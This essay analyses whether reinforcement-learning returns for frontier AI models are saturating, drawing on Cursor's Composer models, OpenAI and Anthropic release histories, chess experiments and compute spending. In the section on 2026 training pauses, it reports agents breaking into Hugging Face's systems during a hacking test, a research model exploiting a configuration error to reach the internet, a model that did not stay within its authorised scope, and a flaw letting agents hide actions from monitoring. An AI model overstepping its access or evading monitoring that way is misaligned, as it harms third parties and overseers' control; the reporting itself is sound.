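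Composer 1.5 illustrates the formula for total training compute. Cursor scaled RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model it used for Composer 1. If RL made up nearly all of the post-training compute and ended up about equal to pretraining compute, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute started at about 0.05, and the 20-fold increase raised total training compute by a factor of only 1.9. Another 20-fold increase on the same base would have multiplied the total by 10.5.

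Cursor instead compared possible base models, chose Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, continued its pretraining, and then ran RL, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Composer 2.5, released two months later, started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint.

| Model | Starting point | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | Undisclosed base | 40.0% | 56.9% |
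| Composer 1.5 | Same base as Composer 1 | 47.9% | 65.9% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 69.3% | 79.8% |

The step from Composer 1 to 1.5 comes closer than most releases to letting an outsider calculate the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute, because the base model stayed the same and Cursor disclosed that it scaled RL "20x". If that refers to compute, RL added 6.1 points per tenfold increase on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 6.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software bugs in several programming languages. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, because Cursor trained Composer 1.5 to keep thinking on hard problems until it found a satisfactory answer.

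The two compute shares give a rough estimate of how much Cursor's own training compute grew from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5. If the base model's compute counts as 1 unit, Cursor's training took 3 units for Composer 2 and 5.7 for Composer 2.5, a 1.9-fold increase. Scores rose by 7.6 and 6.1 points, or 28 and 22 points per tenfold increase in that compute. Robinson's figure of a quarter for the base's share of Composer 2's compute was rounded, but even if the true share was 28%, the gains come to 22 and 18 points per tenfold increase.

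Compute alone is unlikely to have become three or four times as effective within months. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor says it trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and added a way to give feedback at the exact point in an attempt where the model went wrong. Better methods and more tasks probably account for much of the gain. Cursor spent a larger share of compute on its own training in this period without any visible loss of progress, though it reported all of these scores itself.

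The ratio has probably fallen since then. In the same announcement, Cursor said it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the new name of Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times more total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that a Cursor co-founder later put the increase at ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models and said the new model would be about as large as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models. The new model was very probably Grok 4.5, which came out on 8 July 2026 (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* describes Grok 4.5 as the first model the two companies built together.

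The ratio of RL to pretraining compute can fall while RL compute grows substantially, so an outsider who sees only the ratio could mistake growth for a cutback. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* gives no split between the two, but suppose Cursor and SpaceXAI used ten times Composer 2.5's total compute and spent half on pretraining and half on RL. The share spent after pretraining the base model would have dropped from 85% to 50%, yet compute for that stage would have grown almost sixfold, from 0.85 to 5 times Composer 2.5's total. It would have shrunk only if its share had fallen below 8.5%.

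Several things other than saturation could have lowered the ratio. Cursor used to start from a base model that Moonshot had pretrained, and it now does that pretraining itself. It also used to count its extra pretraining on code with RL, but in a model trained from scratch, that becomes ordinary pretraining. Cursor wanted Grok 4.5 to handle science, finance and legal work as well as programming, so it trained the model on a broader mix of data. SpaceX, which bought Cursor, had the chips for this training.

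Pretraining and RL compute can also grow at the same time. According to Cursor, Grok 4.7 has a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and had a longer RL run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. It scored 37.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer and harder version of the test, up from 20.3% for Grok 4.6. The companies have not published compute figures for either stage, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ratio went up or down, or how much of the gain came from RL.

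### Two explanations for the same change

Suppose a developer does lower its RL share deliberately, to get the best model from a fixed budget. A simple model shows why even that is ambiguous. Let P be pretraining compute and R be RL compute, and let each contribute to the score in proportion to its logarithm:

score = a × log₁₀ P + b × log₁₀ R, with P + R fixed

Here a is the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining and b the gain from a tenfold increase in RL. The next unit of compute adds a gain proportional to a / P if used for pretraining and b / R if used for RL. The developer should move compute from one to the other until these gains are equal, which happens when R / P = b / a. The best RL share of the total is therefore b / (a + b).

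| Situation | a | b | Best RL share | Gain if total compute grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 50% | 20 points |
| RL returns halve | 10 | 5 | 33% | 15 points |
| Pretraining returns double | 20 | 10 | 33% | 30 points |

A fall in RL's share of compute from 50% to 33% could mean that RL is worth half as much as before. It could equally mean that the developer has found a better way to pretrain, and that RL works as well as ever. The ratio is the same in both cases, but a tenfold increase in total compute brings 15 points in the first case and 30 in the second. A falling RL share is therefore a warning about RL only if the model's overall gains are shrinking too.

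Small changes in RL's share of compute reveal little, because a wide range of splits gives nearly the same performance. With a = b = 10, a developer that uses 33% of its compute for RL instead of 50% loses half a point, and one that uses 20% loses about two. Most benchmarks are too noisy to detect differences that small, so developers have little reason to aim for an exact split, and the schedule or chip supply may determine it instead. At 1%, however, the loss is 14 points. Much of the early progress from RL may have been a one-time gain as developers moved from far too little RL to a roughly optimal split.

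A truly saturated method would lower the best RL share more. Once a run passes the steep part of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, a tenfold increase in RL compute can bring an eighth of the gain from the previous one. If b fell that far while a stayed the same, the best RL share would drop from 50% to 11%. A developer with too few good tasks would also lower its share, even if new tasks would still bring good returns, because it would hold RL compute constant while the rest of its budget grew. In both cases RL compute would stop growing in absolute terms, so the amount of RL compute is a better sign of trouble than its share.

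Another weakness of the simple model is that it treats pretraining and RL as two ways of raising the same score. Some skills, such as operating a particular piece of software over hundreds of steps, hardly appear in pretraining text, so a developer may have to use a lot of RL compute to teach them. The ratio could then stay high even if each extra unit of RL compute barely improved scores on standard benchmarks.

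### How the best split changes with the budget

Researchers can test directly which split of compute between pretraining and RL works best if the models are small enough to train many times. Shen, Li and colleagues did this with chess, where a program can check every move, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained models on records of human games, trained them on written-out lines of play as a form of reasoning, and then ran RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

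In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. For each total compute budget, they looked for the combination that solved the most test puzzles on the first attempt. With small budgets, the best combination used nearly all the compute for pretraining, because RL achieved little when it started from a weak model. The best RL share grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

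Shen and colleagues then fitted a formula that combines the two stages:

score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ RL compute − log₁₀ reference compute)

The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The function f converts this loss into the score the model would reach with a reference amount of RL. The slope, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This slope rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84) and slightly with model size. In a search over hypothetical budgets using the formula, the best RL share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one.

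In terms of the simple model, b depends on pretraining. A better base model starts RL from a higher score and also gains more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a similar result for programming. Cursor continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter model by three different amounts, then gave each version the same RL run. The versions with lower loss reached higher rewards. Both results suggest that a developer may put more compute into pretraining because it expects to do a lot of RL afterwards.

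We can learn little from the chess results about what happens as RL approaches a ceiling. Shen and colleagues note that most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve, before it flattens, and their formula has no ceiling. They could fit an S-shaped curve reliably only for the 20-million-parameter model. When a test was too easy for the stronger models, those models' measured slopes came out too low, which could make it look as if a better base model had weakened RL. The rise in the best RL share therefore applies while RL still works well, and it could reverse once b starts to fall.

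The small scale of the experiments is another reason for caution. The largest pretraining runs in the main comparison used about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in the largest commercial runs of 2025. Shen and colleagues also checked their results on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints from the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter language model. More pretraining again led to higher scores after RL and a steeper slope, but they didn't look for the best split between pretraining and RL in this check. They also counted operations rather than chip time, so the best share of chip time for RL could be considerably higher than 32%.

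The best split also depended on what the researchers measured. RL steadily raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but among the larger models it barely changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and extra pretraining was often the better way to improve that. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never considered, and sometimes made it more confident in wrong ones. By contrast, Cursor reports that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout RL, as they did for Meta's Muse Spark, which suggests that Composer 2 was also learning to solve new problems.

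For a commercial developer, this means that a large new pretraining run, such as those OpenAI has returned to, can lower the ratio for one model and improve the returns to RL on the next. Outsiders also tend to learn the ratio late. Cursor published its figure for Composer 1.5 on the day of release, and Robinson gave the one for Composer 2 only after users had discovered which base model it came from. Cursor's plan to train a larger model from scratch became public about two months before Grok 4.5 came out, early enough to be useful, but the announcement covered only total compute and not how much of it would go to RL.

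## Do slower or smaller releases point to saturation?

Outsiders rarely learn how a developer divides its compute, but they can see when it releases a model and how much better that model scores. While RL on an existing base model works well, a developer can produce a better model every few months without waiting for another pretraining run. OpenAI, for instance, released o3 four months after o1. If RL stopped working well, we might expect longer gaps between releases or a smaller improvement with each one.

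Releases would also become slower or smaller once RL compute caught up with the overall training budget. Epoch AI expected RL compute to grow fourfold a year after that, so another tenfold increase, like the one from o1 to o3, would take about 20 months. A developer could wait that long for a step that large, or keep releasing every two months with about 26% more RL compute each time. Waiting would look like a stall and frequent releases would look like minor updates, even if each tenfold increase still brought the same gain.

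### OpenAI's releases since o1

Epoch AI publishes release dates with scores on its Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. The table lists the main version of each OpenAI flagship and omits the cheaper and Pro versions. GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, represents its generation, and the rounded score for GPT-6 Astra comes from a later update.

| Model | Release date | Days since previous model | Index score | Gain |
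|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | | 142.7 | |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 120 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | 150.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.1 | 2.4 |
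| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | 167 | 5.9 |

The yearly figures suggest that OpenAI was not running out of improvements. Seven of the nine steps were smaller than 4 points, which could suggest the opposite when they are viewed one at a time.

| Period | Releases | Average gap | Gain per release | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to GPT-5 | 2 | 117 days | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 56 days | 2.4 | 15.8 |

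The gain per release fell by a third because OpenAI began releasing models twice as often. At a steady 15 points a year, a model released four months after its predecessor should score 5 points higher, and one released after four weeks only about 1 point higher.

The faster yearly pace depends heavily on the last model, GPT-6 Astra. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the index rose by 12.0 points a year, about the same as before GPT-5. Astra then added almost 6 points in eight weeks. A second composite measure, from Artificial Analysis (2026), also put Astra well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, at 53 to 47. But Astra was trained in OpenAI's largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so RL may account for only part of the jump. The safer reading is that the yearly pace held steady up to July 2026 while the gains per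 release got smaller.

Anthropic's Opus models followed a similar pattern. From Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026, the successive gains on Epoch AI's index were 5.0, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.9 points. The whole series rose at 17.5 points a year, although the two small gains in the middle could have looked like a slowdown.

### How long a real slowdown takes to show

OpenAI's progress as of GPT-5.1's release would have wrongly suggested saturation. Its main model that day scored only 2.6 points more than o3 had seven months earlier, a pace of 4.4 points a year. Four weeks later, GPT-5.2 added 3.7 points.

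Version names make the record harder to read. GPT-5.1 sounds like an advance on GPT-5, but it scored slightly lower. OpenAI also sells Pro versions of some models, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, which is more than GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July. As a result, OpenAI's best score across all versions did not improve for over four months, from April to September, although its main versions showed an ordinary improvement in the middle of that period. Either series is usable, as long as the observer does not switch between them.

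The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are each 5 to 6 points wide. If the two errors are independent, the measured gain of 2.4 points has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

If RL stopped contributing, it would take about a year to confirm the slowdown from yearly gains. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. The second rate gives a rough idea of progress without large-scale RL. If the pace dropped from 14 to 6, the index would be 4 points below trend after six months, which is less than two standard errors, and 8 points below after a year, which is more than three.

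OpenAI's record before o1 is an example of slow progress on this index. Between March 2023 and August 2024, the company followed GPT-4 with five more versions, from the June 2023 update to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The score rose from 126.2 to 129.1, or about 2 points a year, although the true pace is unclear because Epoch AI's interval for the original GPT-4 is so wide. OpenAI kept releasing models throughout, so the timing of releases gave no sign of the slowdown. OpenAI released o1-preview five weeks after the last of these models, and it scored 6.7 points higher. A low yearly gain can therefore show that one line of models has stalled, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the developer will release next.

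### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's clearest reason for slowing down in 2026 was safety. In July, agents it was testing in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). RL consists mostly of generating attempts, which requires inference, so the order would have halted much of the RL on programming and other agentic tasks. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked.

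OpenAI cited a separate concern, Astra's cyber capabilities, for slowing the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which met the "Critical" threshold in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and had restarted the large RL run on 28 August.

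Anthropic slowed down too. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

In another pause, OpenAI stopped RL and internal use of its frontier models on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed both activities on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

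OpenAI also held back a model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Releases resumed on 9 November, when Anthropic upgraded its top model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

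This barely shows in the release dates. Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, the average gap since GPT-5. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, slightly less than the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both came out before the July break-in. One reason is that a released model reflects training done earlier. The larger RL runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so their effect would show up only in later models. If a developer can pause its biggest RL run without a visible gap in its releases, release dates can't be a sensitive measure of how well RL is working.

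OpenAI's conduct suggests that it wasn't using safety to cover up disappointing results. It restarted its largest RL run once the new security requirements were in place, whereas a company that no longer expected much from RL could have used the security problems as an excuse to cancel it. Those problems were also real. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Still, this doesn't establish how much better GPT-6.1 Astra was than its predecessor.

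The effect of these measures will outlast the pauses. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow the pace of releases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. With a fixed number of chips, an RL run that spent nearly all its compute on generating attempts would then produce about 17% fewer attempts in the same time, or take 72 days instead of 60 to produce the same number. The gaps between OpenAI's releases could lengthen for these reasons alone, so a longer gap is weaker evidence of saturation than it would have been in 2025.

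### Chips, rivals and unreleased models

A run on the scale of Astra's can't start until the developer has a data centre with enough chips and power, so late construction delays the next big model. In a list of release dates, this delay looks the same as one caused by poor RL results. To tell them apart, an observer has to check the dates against news of data-centre openings and chip deliveries.

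Competition, by contrast, encourages earlier releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four weeks after GPT-5.1, and 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the top position on Epoch AI's index. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day. The dates don't prove that one company was reacting to another, but a developer that fears losing customers has more reason than one with a comfortable lead to release a small improvement now instead of a larger one in three months.

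Comparing rivals also helps show whether a stall is general. Epoch AI lists no new Pro model from Google between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and the end of July, and Google's May and July Flash models scored about the same as that Pro model. Over the same period, OpenAI's main model gained about 5 points and Anthropic's Opus gained between 6 and 7. A general limit on RL would have slowed all three companies, so the cause of Google's flat scores is probably specific to Google.

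Developers may also use an advance to make a model cheaper. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra gives better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 generates output up to 30% faster than its predecessor, and charges less for it. An index of top scores understates the progress in such releases.

Finally, a developer may keep its best model for its own use. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* points out that METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research concerned an unreleased system called Model 4. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released at about the same time, was a variant of Model 3. Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in capability, so the hidden lead was probably small. Even so, Anthropic's public models were at least one behind its internal ones, and progress can continue during a gap in releases.

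### Which kind of gap would be evidence

Small gains between releases are, on their own, almost no evidence of saturation. Frequent releases would produce them whether or not RL was saturating, and OpenAI's gains per release shrank while its yearly pace held up. A fall in yearly gains that lasted a year and appeared at several developers would be much better evidence that progress had slowed, though it would not show that RL was the cause.

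A long gap between releases is stronger evidence of saturation once the observer has ruled out other explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a six-month gap between a developer's flagships in a given year is 40% if RL is saturating and 25% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which is weak evidence. Now suppose that in either case there is a 20% chance of a gap that coincides with a safety pause or a chip shortage. That leaves a 20% chance of an unexplained gap if RL is saturating and 5% if it isn't, a ratio of 4.

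The evidence would be stronger still if the developer had finished a training run during the gap and decided that the model was not good enough to release. That would rule out a delay as the explanation, and the decision would reflect the company's own tests, which are more detailed than anything outsiders have. Observers would also need to know that the company wasn't using a better model internally, and that the failed run had added RL to a proven base model, since otherwise the problem might be in the pretraining.

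GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case so far, but it doesn't point to saturation. OpenAI gave a safety reason for holding it back, was in the middle of a security overhaul at the time, and released a successor within two months. OpenAI also hasn't had a long gap between flagship releases since it began selling reasoning models. The longest is still the 120 days from o1 to o3, when RL was scaling fastest.

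## Does spending on other things mean developers have given up on RL?

A developer that holds back a model still has to pay for its chips, and how it uses them shows where it expects progress to come from. Compute that doesn't go to RL can go to a larger pretraining run, longer reasoning for customers, experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write), or learning from how people use a released model. A developer that had given up on RL would move chips to some of these uses, but so would one whose pretraining had improved or one with more customers than it could serve.

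Developers last made a large shift in compute in 2024 and 2025, from pretraining to RL. Many observers took this as a sign that pretraining was exhausted, and enough time has now passed to judge whether they were right.

### The move away from pretraining

In early 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had about ten times more pretraining than GPT-4, and withdrew it within months. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier whole-number generation had used about 100 times more than the last. Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI had used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If they are right and the series includes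 GPT-5.2, OpenAI gained more than 10 points on Epoch AI's index in a year without a new base model.

Pretraining had clearly slowed. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period, but the resulting models weren't clearly better than their rivals. Ord wrote in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that developers had played down the end of the era of pretraining scaling.

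However, developers had a good reason to switch to RL even if pretraining was working as well as ever. Most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, so tripling post-training would cost another $4 million and tripling pretraining another $400 million. Epoch AI judged that with the new RL methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining, which made each extra dollar at least 100 times as useful in RL. The dollar amounts are rough, and GPT-4.5 may have cost nearly as much as the $500 million or so that xAI spent on Grok 4, but the comparison depends on the hundredfold ratio, not the exact amounts.

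On those terms, developers would have moved to RL whether or not pretraining was exhausted, so the move was almost no evidence either way.

GPT-4.5's short life is not much more informative. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, so a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of RL could match one with ten times the budget. A very large model with little RL looks like poor value by comparison. For a fair test of pretraining, GPT-4.5's base model would have needed as much RL as the smaller one. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, better base models gained more from RL.

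Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model because it was short of time, not because pretraining had hit a limit. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at programming, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. RL on a larger model is slower and costs more, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. Scaling RL also takes many experiments and good tasks, which take time to build. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did as much RL on the smaller model as it could manage and released the result.

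### How far pretraining came back

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected RL to soon take up so much of the training budget that tripling RL would mean tripling the whole budget, and developers would then go back to making the whole run bigger. A year later, according to Axios, GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far. This fits the prediction, although the run's size doesn't show how much of it was pretraining.

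Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, and that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had gained significantly from scaling up pretraining. They estimated that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably less than 5% of its pretraining compute when the model came out, and that it remained small for Gemini 3 compared with other developers'. The pretraining problems were specific to OpenAI, but observers had mistaken them for a general limit while Google, a close rival, was relying mostly on pretraining.

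This account comes from outside analysts, and the companies' own statements support it only in part. Meta reports a far more efficient pretraining method, and Cursor and SpaceXAI say they have moved to larger base models for Grok, but none of them gives a figure for pretraining compute. Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025. Outsiders therefore can't say how much pretraining has come back.

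Anyone who concluded from the 2025 figures that pretraining was exhausted would have been wrong within about a year, and a future move away from RL could mislead people in the same way. One difference is that RL was about 100 times cheaper to scale than pretraining in 2025, whereas a developer that now spends similar amounts on both would pay about the same to triple either. A clear preference for pretraining would then show that the developer expects more from it, but not that RL had got worse.

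Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also points to a reason for returning to pretraining even if RL hasn't hit a ceiling. Late in pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits from each token. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, it learns at most 1 bit from a whole attempt, which may be 10,000 tokens long. Ord hypothesizes that RL therefore teaches the chosen skills in depth, while pretraining also improves thousands of skills that nobody had in mind. If so, a developer that wanted a broader model would invest in pretraining however well RL was working.

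The same arithmetic could also count against RL. If attempts grow from 10,000 tokens to a million, as they may on long agentic tasks, the information per token falls to a hundredth. Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that graders could raise them by giving partial credit. If a developer returned to pretraining because its models learned too little from long tasks, that would be evidence of falling returns to RL, but outsiders would need the developer's explanation to know the reason.

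### Compute that never reaches a final run

Most research and development (R&D) compute goes to work outside the two final training stages. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers' R&D compute spending with the cost of training their released models.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
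|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI's comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Denain and Wu matched each period to models released one quarter later, since a developer spends the money some months before release. They then converted each model's training operations into dollars:

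cost = operations / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁴ operations of pretraining cost about $2.2 million on the H800 chips that Denain and Wu assumed. The same number of RL operations at 10% utilisation costs about $5.6 million. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different utilisations and prices to see how uncertain the result was.

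The shares of spending that go to final runs are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the research behind them stays in the total. Z.ai's R&D figure leaves out chips it owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation in RL, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make the same RL run two to five times as expensive. But none of these corrections is likely to make final runs the majority of spending.

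This makes R&D totals a poor guide to RL. If a developer with OpenAI's 2024 budget spent half of its final-run money on RL, or about $250 million, doubling that amount would add only 5% to its R&D compute spending, too little for any outside estimate to detect. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its flagship's final run got smaller that year.

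Spending a growing share on experiments is also ambiguous. A developer whose RL recipe had stopped improving would run more experiments to find a better one, but developers also ran many in 2024 and 2025 because RL was new and improving quickly. Denain and Wu suggest that companies at the frontier need more experiments than those that can copy what works, which would explain MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's. Many of the experiments are also RL runs. In the research by Khatri and colleagues, the longest run took less than a quarter of the GPU-hours.

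### Synthetic data and learning from use

Spending on synthetic data can be partly spending on RL. Kourabi and Patel say that developers reuse attempts from earlier RL runs in other stages, such as mid-training, which comes between pretraining and post-training. Microsoft AI similarly trained fresh models to imitate about a million successful attempts. If a developer spent more on generating such data and less on its final RL run, its RL compute would appear to fall, even though the model would still be learning from RL.

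Epoch AI also points out that when a large model writes training data for a smaller one, it isn't clear whether the large model's own training should count towards the smaller model's total. Two developers could do the same work and report very different RL shares, depending on whether they count it.

Developers can train models on how customers use them, for example on whether they accept or undo a suggested edit. Kourabi and Patel say that carefully selected user data let Cursor and Windsurf, another maker of AI coding tools, train competitive models without the resources of a large laboratory. They consider Google especially well placed to do the same, because it owns products such as Docs and Sheets and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. They think internal politics are a bigger obstacle there than technology.

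A move towards user data would be stronger evidence about a developer's supply of tasks than about its view of RL. The developer may be short of good hand-built tasks, or may find that customers provide better ones for less. Either way, it may well use RL to learn from that data. The compute would then still be RL compute, and only the source of the reward would have changed.

### Serving customers

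Ord emphasises longer reasoning as an alternative to RL. A developer could get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer. This would appear in its accounts as a higher cost of serving customers, but so would an increase in the number of customers.

Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far when it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. The table is based on the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The free-access figures are the outlet's estimates of upper limits, so the last row is a lower limit.

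| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

Anthropic's cost of serving paying customers more than doubled in a year, but its revenue grew 14-fold. Customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Growth in demand is more than enough to explain the higher serving costs. If anything, successful RL would raise those costs, because customers use a model more when it can finish longer tasks.

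These figures are mild evidence that Anthropic still expected a lot from training and research. A dollar spent on serving paying customers brought in about $1.14 of revenue in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later. Anthropic says demand exceeds its available compute, so on average each chip it kept for research cost it far more in lost sales than before. If Anthropic had stopped believing in further training, it would have had a strong reason to sell that capacity. Instead, the share for training, research and internal use rose from at least 51% to at least 66%.

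But none of this is specific to RL, and one item in the last row has been growing very quickly. Rai (2026) reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold from January to September 2026, roughly doubling every month. Employees use Claude to write code, run experiments, and generate and process training data. The value at customer prices overstates the cost, since serving paying customers cost Anthropic only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. Even so, internal use now takes up chips that could be used for training runs, and Anthropic presents it as a way to develop the next model faster.

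### A rising bill during an RL pause

Anthropic's third quarter shows that total compute spending is a poor guide to how much RL a developer is doing. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reported that compute costs rose to 58% of revenue. On revenue of $17.0 billion, that is about $9.8 billion, some 77% more than in the second quarter and more than in the whole first half of the year. Yet that summer Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, for reasons unrelated to returns, and told investors that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

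Higher prices also explain part of the increase. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that about $5 billion of the quarter's compute came from short-term contracts, which cost Anthropic significantly more than its long-term ones. If the short-term chips cost 50% more, for example, the same capacity at long-term prices would have cost about $8.2 billion instead of $9.8 billion. So we can't tell from dollar figures how much more computing Anthropic did, or how much of it was RL.

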